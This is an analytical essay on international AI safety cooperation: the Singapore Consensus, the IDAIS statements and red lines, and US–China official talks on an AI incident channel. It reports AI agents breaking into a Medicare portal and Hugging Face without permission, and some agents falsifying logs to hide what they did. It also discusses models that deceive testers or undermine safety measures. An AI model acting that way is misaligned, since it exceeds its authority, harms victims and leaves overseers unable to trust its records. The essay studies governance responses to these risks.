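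Nobody from CAISI, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is on the 2026 list, even in a private capacity. The list doesn't show whether the organisers invited them. The absence of the three Chinese developers matters most for the work on open-weight models, which the contributors have made a priority. Alibaba is the only leading Chinese publisher of open weights on the list, with one person.

Officials of other institutes in the Network could compare views with people from Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, who test models in China, but CAISI could not because it was absent. No US federal agency appears on either list, though many American scientists from universities, companies and non-profits took part.

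Only ten of the 120 people work for one of the large developers in the table. The Singapore Consensus is therefore mostly an agreement among academics, non-profits and officials about what companies and funders should work on. This makes the list limited evidence of what the companies themselves plan to do, though it doesn't make the group's judgement wrong.

### Why rivals can agree on research topics

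*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which countries accept a common goal and work towards it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The ministers who signed the Seoul statement were coordinating, while the British and American institutes collaborated when they tested o1. The distinction explains much of the agreement in Singapore, because a list of research topics needs only coordination. Laboratories in Shanghai and San Francisco can both decide to study models that recognise when they are being tested, and they don't need to share code to do so.

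The researchers also knew one another's work. American and Chinese scientists co-author more AI papers than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

Rival governments have sometimes gone further. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and Americans could explain the early locks without revealing how their weapons worked. AI safety research is often harder to separate from other AI research. For example, a well-known training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, makes models both better behaved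 and more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask four questions about any proposed cooperation:

1. Could it advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere?
2. Could it help the rival's AI more than one's own?
3. Could it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks?
4. Could it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

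#### A low-risk topic: defining an AI incident

American and Chinese experts could write a common definition of an AI incident, with rules for which incidents to report. This wouldn't make any model more capable or help either country gain much on the other, because the experts would only be organising what they already know. They could write the definition without discussing real cases, so it need not expose secrets, and neither side would get access to the other's systems.

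The last question still carries some risk, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries. A country could push for a definition that covers its rival's usual accidents but few of its own. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese misuse of standards bodies has been the exception. Experts can also object to a draft definition.

The risk rises once the two sides exchange reports of real incidents. A report that an agent broke into a power company's network might also describe the weakness the agent exploited. The experts would have to agree on which details to leave out, and leaving out too many would make the reports useless. Both editions still favour sharing such information, and compare it with how competing aircraft makers cooperate on safety.

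#### A high-risk topic: drawing out hacking ability

Suppose the same experts develop methods to measure how well a model can hack. To find the worst that a criminal could do with it, they need to get the model's best performance. But a method that improves a model's performance in a test can also improve it outside the test. In one early example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

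So the work could help a rival directly, which is the second concern. The test would also give anyone who wanted a better hacking model a score to aim for. A realistic test might require details of the networks that each country wants to protect. If the two sides ran it together, each might get access to the other's models or testing software and could tamper with them. The last three concerns apply strongly to this topic, and the first applies only somewhat less, since measuring an ability doesn't by itself increase it.

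Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still work together on some parts of evaluation, such as comparing how reliable their tests are, sharing general testing software, or studying less sensitive behaviour such as bias. The 2025 Singapore Consensus makes a similar distinction. It says it could be in a country's interest to warn others that a new model poses a global danger, but that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

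#### What the four questions leave out

Bucknall and colleagues use four questions to assess the risks of cooperation, and leave its benefits to later research. A topic could pass easily because it hardly matters. Hacking tests do badly on these questions, but they may be among the most valuable things to compare, since an attack using a widely available model could hit either country. A government would have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

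Their judgements aren't independent evidence for the Singapore Consensus either. Ben Bucknall and Saad Siddiqui contributed to its 2026 edition, and their co-authors include Bengio and Mindermann. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper when they claim that cooperation on some safety research has few drawbacks. The reasoning is sound enough for a definition of incidents, but a reader who doubts the general claim would want to hear from someone outside this group, preferably with experience in intelligence.

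### Has the document changed anything?

The organisers have fairly modest aims. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written for the OECD's AI website, IMDA officials hope that governments and developers will use the first edition as a research roadmap and a common vocabulary, and that it will draw universities into the field. They see particular value for South-East Asia, where countries are adopting AI quickly and have little influence over how foreign companies build it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, on the SCAI conference website, adds the aim of encouraging international research projects.

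It is hard to tell whether a laboratory has followed the list. The first draft drew on agendas that the leading developers and institutes had already published, so a company could work on half of the topics without changing its plans. Better evidence would be a research fund that chose projects from the list, a technical standard that adopted its definitions, or a joint paper by scientists from American and Chinese companies who had met in Singapore. In the summary and introduction to the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann ask for more money for safety research but don't credit the first edition with raising any. They write that spending on AI's capabilities continues to outpace spending on safety.

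There are two possible signs of influence in China. The first is the open-weight framework that Tse and Galeev published with colleagues from Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026. Four months earlier, both men had helped produce a Consensus that made open weights a priority. Z.ai had no contributor in Singapore, but some of the same ideas may have reached it through this collaboration. However, Concordia AI had worked on such frameworks since at least 2025, so it might have written this one even without the Consensus.

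The second is that Zhou Bowen both sits on the Singapore committee and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. If Chinese standards later include double-blind testing or checks for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, the Singapore discussions may be part of the reason. TC260's 2026 priorities show no clear sign of this yet.

The meetings have also become more useful. Attendees can now meet ByteDance or Huawei employees and ask them about safety research, which was not possible at the first meeting. These contacts can help later projects even if nobody cites the document.

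### A list that binds no one

A sceptic could say that the Singapore Consensus covers nearly every topic in AI safety without committing anyone to work on them. The first edition ranges from measurement science to mathematical proofs that a system is safe, and it doesn't rank the topics or attach a budget, a deadline or a responsible organisation to any of them. When nearly every safety researcher can find their own subject in a list of priorities, the list gives them little reason to change what they work on.

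In 2026, the Singapore Consensus partly addressed this criticism by identifying three urgent groups of problems (misuse, open-weight models, and AI that resists oversight) and adding a guide for policymakers. But the guide sets out about 35 priorities under seven headings, from children's safety to chemical weapons, so a minister with money for five projects would still have to choose among them. A shorter list would have been more useful but harder to agree on, because any ranking would have implied that some participants' work mattered less.

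The document was never meant to bind anyone, which answers the complaint that it doesn't. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". IMDA officials reply to the other complaint that it is "not merely a list of ideas", since it gives researchers in different countries a common agenda. That is a reasonable defence of a research document. Scientists who attend as individuals cannot commit their employers, and if the organisers had asked for commitments, company lawyers and government diplomats would have taken over the drafting.

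But Casper and Mindermann also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds them accountable. This makes the lack of commitments harder to dismiss. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. The contributors consider the science on this problem fairly mature, and think that progress now depends mainly on companies adopting common standards and on safeguards that users can't easily remove. More agreement about research would do little to help. Someone would have to persuade or require the companies to act, and the contributors put policy outside the document's scope.

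## Unofficial dialogues between scientists and companies

The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy, but many of the scientists who contributed to it also attend smaller private dialogues, where they recommend rules for governments to impose on developers. The best known of these are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have produced five joint statements since October 2023.

### How a private dialogue works

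A few well-known people usually issue the invitations, and a small organisation handles the other arrangements. Four computer scientists started IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs it. The forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and is now independent (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

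Most of the known funding comes from American foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Some Chinese officials might distrust IDAIS because of this funding, although two of the five meetings took place in China and Chinese institutions co-hosted the Shanghai meeting.

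The participants spend a day or more discussing risks and agreeing on a statement, then present it to people with more power. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been courtesy. During the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, and other experts. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that he encouraged them to deepen their collaboration.

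The dialogues vary in how much they disclose. IDAIS publishes its statements and the names of those who sign them, but not the names of most officials it meets. Other dialogues publish less, or nothing. Secrecy lets experts try out ideas without any government having to defend them. Still, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants could reveal something about their country's AI capabilities that their government wants to keep secret.

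### The Ditchley statement and the Beijing red lines

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full statement. The scientists wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a system crossed "red lines", which the scientists had not yet defined, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

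The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Beijing in March 2024. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines and describes the list as incomplete.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or build a system as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and help |
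| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross another line |

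The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, even if the system never uses it. This is strict but practical, because before release testers can measure what a model is able to do but can't observe what it will do afterwards. The line on deception also protects the tests, because a good result on the other four lines means very little if the model can fool its testers.

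None of the lines has a numerical threshold, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites in 2026 without anyone telling them to, which seems close to the line on cyberattacks, but the statement doesn't define a "serious" loss. The scientists knew somebody would have to turn the lines into tests, and asked for this to be done before any model came near crossing one.

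They also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Each country would register large training runs and adopt the same minimum rules, and developers would have to show convincingly that their models stayed within them. An international audit would check each country's rules, and a country that failed the audit could lose access to global markets for its AI. None of the summit declarations includes an enforcement system like this.

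### Venice, Shanghai and London

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which IDAIS scientists drew up in Venice in September 2024, proposes early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release.

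Under the other two proposals, national authorities would prepare a joint plan for severe AI incidents, and new funds would pay for research into ways to verify what developers, and eventually states, claim about their models. The scientists asked governments to treat safety as a separate area in which rivals could cooperate while competing on everything else.

The text of the Venice statement is relatively vague about the risks, as Futurism complained, but it refers readers to the Beijing red lines, which are fairly specific.

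In the July 2025 Shanghai statement on AI deception, the signatories argued that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They called for monitoring before and after release, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

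The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, turned to AI-driven attacks by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights the declaration's most alarming forecast, that groups or individuals with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full declaration in Chinese and English. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They asked for a legal compact because they didn't think voluntary promises were enough. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which the Singapore contributors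 also favoured in July.

The London statement mentions loss of control only briefly, near the end. Shifting the focus away from it may have been good diplomacy, because the US and Chinese governments disagree about a great deal but neither wants hackers to shut down its power grid.

### Who signed

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a governance scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, signed all of the first four statements. Hinton joined in Beijing. Other prominent Chinese signatories include Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng, who all advise on AI policy or have held office in China.

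Developers have been much less represented. According to IDAIS, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing red lines, but nobody from an American frontier developer did. In Venice the signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, as did a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. No employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot appears on any of the four lists of signatories.

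### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The longest-running private dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, mostly concerns military AI. It began in October 2019, and the two teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They meet in third countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, have funded the dialogue.

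Several members described the dialogue's history in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, feared that each country would build military AI because it had misread what the other was doing. He also believed that the useful rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread from there. The participants he and others described are scholars and former officials. Nobody on the panel worked for an AI developer, though Meserole has since moved to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

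The teams soon found that they were using the same words differently, so they wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions each government had published of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" rather than trying to agree on one. Two governments that promise to limit such weapons haven't agreed on much if one defines them far more narrowly than the other.

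Xiao Qian, who has attended from the beginning, thinks the dialogue met its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but she admitted in 2025 that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

### The Geneva meetings

In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss AI's risks and encourage more spending on safety research. The Financial Times first reported the meetings in January 2024. Governments knew about them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*.

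The Shaikh Group, a conflict mediation organisation, convened the dialogues, as Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reported. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Google DeepMind did not attend, though DeepMind received a briefing, according to DailyAI.

American developers met Chinese academics in Geneva, and five months later Chinese developers signed a statement with Western academics in Beijing. American and Chinese companies have rarely met each other in these dialogues.

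### Did governments use any of it?

The dialogues' influence on official statements is hard to prove, because companies, institutes and other groups were proposing similar things at the same time. The best evidence would be a distinctive phrase that appeared in a private statement before an official one, along with a person who could have passed it on.

CnAISDA's launch document comes closest to meeting this test. It includes early-warning thresholds, a term the scientists in Venice had used five months earlier, and its wording on catastrophic and existential risks is nearly the same as the Beijing statement's. Yao, Xue and Fu signed both the Venice and Beijing statements and are closely involved with CnAISDA. The link is strong, but it shows three people taking their own ideas into an organisation they helped to build, and that organisation can't impose the thresholds on anybody.

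Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Singaporean regulator IMDA, is a similar link. Ong signed in Venice seven months before IMDA held its first meeting of scientists.

The Seoul ministers' statement is a weaker case. Ten weeks after the Beijing dialogue, the ministers named dangerous abilities that cover much of the red lines on weapons, deception and replication. But some developers were already testing for these dangers, and China didn't sign, even though its officials had heard the scientists' proposal in person.

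In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams can fairly claim some influence on this. Brookings had written in April of that year that both teams supported the principle. Forrest later gave much of the credit to the glossary, which is too generous because the United States had adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022. But the private talks may have helped show American officials that China could accept it too.

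The London statement may not have influenced the government actions that followed it, because models' hacking ability had just jumped and officials could notice that without a scientific conference. A month after the statement, Scott Bessent said official talks would aim to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", as Concordia AI reported. In June, Donald Trump issued an executive order on testing models for hacking ability. Both resemble what the scientists had asked for, except that the order relies on developers' consent and the scientists wanted a legal compact.

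### The same people, in different cities

Ryan Hass of Brookings has heard plenty of scepticism about such dialogues, both in government and since. One common complaint is that the same people keep meeting, and the lists of signatories support it. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier statements. Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, signed the first four statements and contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, according to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025). We learn little from agreement among people who already agreed.

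However, the newcomers in Shanghai were well chosen, since two of the eleven work at CAICT, which tests Chinese models. People who meet repeatedly can probably also speak more frankly than strangers.

Sceptics also say that companies send nobody with authority. This fits the American companies better than the Chinese ones. A researcher at Anthropic can't commit the company, but Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive. His case is more worrying for the organisers, because Zhipu still had no published safety framework more than two years after he signed the red lines. Tang Jie also signed a later appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories*. Even Zhang's signature seems to have changed little that outsiders could see, at least until Z.ai's staff helped to write the open-weight framework of November 2026.

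In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, replied to Hass that private experts can look for policies both governments might accept, while each government keeps "total deniability". He doesn't claim that these experts can make policy. He says officials rely on them because officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. Hass added that progress is uneven, with several fruitless meetings followed by a productive one. That may well be true, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since a breakthrough could follow any fruitless meeting.

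A simpler argument for the private talks is that they continued when the official ones stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the US and Chinese governments went more than two years after May 2024 without an official AI dialogue. Her centre and Brookings held at least three rounds of unofficial talks in that time.

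## The official talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks on AI between the United States and China resumed in September 2026, after agents built on OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers. Both governments could easily imagine the next such incident occurring between their countries. They have since agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but the channel was not yet working in mid-November.

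### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments issued separate accounts of the May 2024 Geneva session and no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. Both governments were still making much the same complaints in 2026.

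Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, in almost the same words. The promise covers only one decision about one kind of weapon, and neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. It also gave neither side a way to check whether the other was keeping it.

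### The agreement of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors". According to The Straits Times, the May and September meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, with the details coming in September.

On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks did not cover chip export controls, although Beijing has wanted to reopen that subject more than any other.

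The Chinese account was much shorter. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, has one sentence on AI. It mentions a dialogue but not the American proposal. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, told reporters the talks had been "not bad".

Xi arrived in Washington four days later. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, was written before the AI agreement was announced and described a summit that had ended without a formal one. Late that same night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing both the dialogue and the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

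The two governments described nearly the same agreement under different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and, according to The Straits Times, a channel for "AI incidents". Both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits and meet again by the end of November.

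The difference in names probably has little practical effect for now, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could cause trouble if officials use the term to define what counts as an incident. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so somebody could later argue that the definition excludes ordinary agents, even though breaking into a website did not require superintelligence.

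The governments also disagree about how their dialogue fits into international AI governance. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the UN's central role in governing AI before saying that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington about the technology, according to Xinhua. The Trump administration rejects that role for the UN. Beijing can therefore treat the dialogue as part of a larger international system, while Washington can treat it as a private arrangement between the two leading AI powers. They can exchange warnings without settling this disagreement, but they might need to settle it if they ever wanted other countries to join.

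### What was said in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in control. He also warned against overestimating how much the two countries' interests overlap.

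Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. China also said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House did not publish its own account in the following days.

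Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account doesn't mention the military.

If Bessent is right, the leaders went much further than Biden and Xi did in Lima. Armies already use AI to identify objects in drone footage and assess threats, so "any military decisions" would cover many small choices as well as large ones. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi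 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even a clear rule requiring a human to be present would change very little if that person had no time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. An officer with a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but may have no time to disagree with it.

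Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it. "Human control" could include weapons, but could equally refer to chatbots or to agents that people can't switch off. The military understanding is best treated as Bessent's description of an attitude the two presidents share, at least until Beijing repeats it.

### Who runs the dialogue

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and He Lifeng for China. Both men mainly deal with economic policy. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials were preparing the next session as part of the trade talks, and gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place.

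The number of sessions so far is unclear. United Daily News counts the September talks as the first. But the financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, which she didn't name.

Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA has a visible role. This is strange if the two sides really intend to compare ways of testing models, since the expertise is at CAISI and among CnAISDA's members, rather than with Treasury officials and trade negotiators. Economic officials already meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, but a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt talks about AI accidents, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

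In separate military talks, the two governments agreed in September to speed up work on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss this, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The two sides are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes slow progress to disagreements among American officials. The delay to the AI channel is not surprising when an agreement about ships and aircraft, which both militaries have decades of experience with, is also taking a long time.

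Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither leader has said publicly what he wants from the meeting when it comes to AI. The summit may be most useful as a deadline, because officials on both sides will want to show their presidents something finished. A short text that defines what counts as an incident and names a contact in each government would be a good result, and more useful than another general statement about human control.

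### How a warning would travel

Connecting the two governments is the easy part of the incident channel, which people often compare to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In an AI incident, a private company controls the agents and may not know what they have done, whereas in a missile crisis each government controlled its own missiles and knew whether it had launched one. A warning therefore has to pass through six steps, the first two before either government is involved.

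| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers monitor their own agents | Developers monitor their own agents; the regulator has called for more monitoring and traceability |
| Company reports to its government | No federal duty; some states require reports | Duty to report serious cybersecurity incidents; several agencies share oversight of AI |
| Threshold for telling the other country | None published | None published |
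| Message | Senior officials contact their counterparts directly | Senior officials contact their counterparts directly |
| Verification | No agreed method | No agreed method |
| Response | The developer can stop its agents; no agreed joint procedure | The developer can stop its agents; no agreed joint procedure |

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other.

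The United States has no federal system for reporting AI safety incidents. Bills to create one have stalled in Congress, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator. Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no regulatory powers but is developing ways for the government to receive such reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in at a foreign website might not qualify.

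China has much more power over its companies, and since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But that rule deals mainly with attacks on an operator's own systems, so a developer whose agent has attacked somebody else might not think it applies. According to Delo, several ministries share responsibility for AI and some of them lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work at research institutes that can't make a company hand over its internal records.

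The threshold depends on what the governments count as an incident. Triolo suggests using an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country as the trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should be reported to both leaders quickly.

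Triolo's trigger would produce more warnings, many of them trivial. Officials who receive a message every week about a harmless break-in may pay less attention to the one that matters. Chan's trigger would avoid that problem, but a government might not hear about an agent that had been inside a power company's network for a month without damaging anything. A reasonable compromise would be to send routine cases to technical staff and alert senior officials only when a case involves harm or sensitive systems. Triolo thinks the channel will need technical staff in any case and suggests that they could work within existing safety institutes, which would give CAISI a role.

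By mid-November the governments hadn't set up a working channel. They relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This works if the officials know each other and are available, but it is a poor arrangement for an incident that unfolds in minutes or happens after Bessent or He has left his job.

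### The Australian case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The exact day in August when OpenAI found out is not known. If it was 1 August, detection took 44 days and the report to Canberra took another 40. If it was 31 August, detection took 74 days and the report took 10. In either case, more than half of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report, and even a perfect hotline would not have shortened that part.

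If the portal had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to detect the break-in and then tell Washington, which no federal law required it to do. American officials would then have had to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report to Beijing. It would have met Triolo's trigger, but probably not Chan's unless the agent had done real damage. Under Bessent's proposal, someone would have had to judge whether a breach of a health portal was a national security event, and Americans and Chinese might well have disagreed. Meanwhile, Chinese security staff might have found the intrusion themselves and traced it to an American company.

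Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. China would have had more.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows a similar weakness in detection. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Because the victim knew about the attack before the developer did, a notification system that relies only on the developer would have been days late. It would therefore make sense for the channel to carry questions from the victim's government too.

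### Would the other side believe it?

When one government tells the other that an intrusion was an accident, whether the message is believable depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose Beijing has found an American agent in a Chinese network and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it was sent deliberately. If Washington then calls to say it was an accident, Beijing has no reason to change its estimate, because a guilty government would say the same thing.

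Suppose Washington calls before Beijing has noticed anything. A government that had lost control of an agent might do this eight times in ten. An attacker might do it once in ten, because the call would expose the operation. The odds against a deliberate intrusion then rise from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, which leaves a probability of about 3 per cent that somebody sent the agent on purpose. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for similar ones. An early warning is stronger evidence of innocence than a late explanation, but Washington can give one only if the developer has detected the incident and reported it quickly.

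A government could support its explanation with evidence, most obviously the developer's logs of what the agent did. But the logs may reveal how the model works, or expose a weakness in the victim's network that someone else could use. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The agents at Hugging Face also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, so a developer could hand over its records in good faith and still mislead the other side.

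The last step is the response. The developer can usually stop its agents, and the victim can fix the vulnerability they used, so much of this work doesn't require an agreement between governments. But the governments do need to agree on how each will behave while the facts are uncertain. For example, they could promise to wait a certain number of hours before retaliating against an attack that the other side has reported as an accident, though neither has announced anything like this.

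A crisis line is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The line worked, but Chinese officials chose not to use it, possibly because they didn't want to appear to be explaining themselves to Washington. A government could make the same choice after an AI incident, particularly an embarrassing one.

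### What developers asked for

In 2026, some developers wanted the governments to go much further. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a coordinated pace of development. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone, but the third requires Beijing's participation.

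In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also warned in an essay that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

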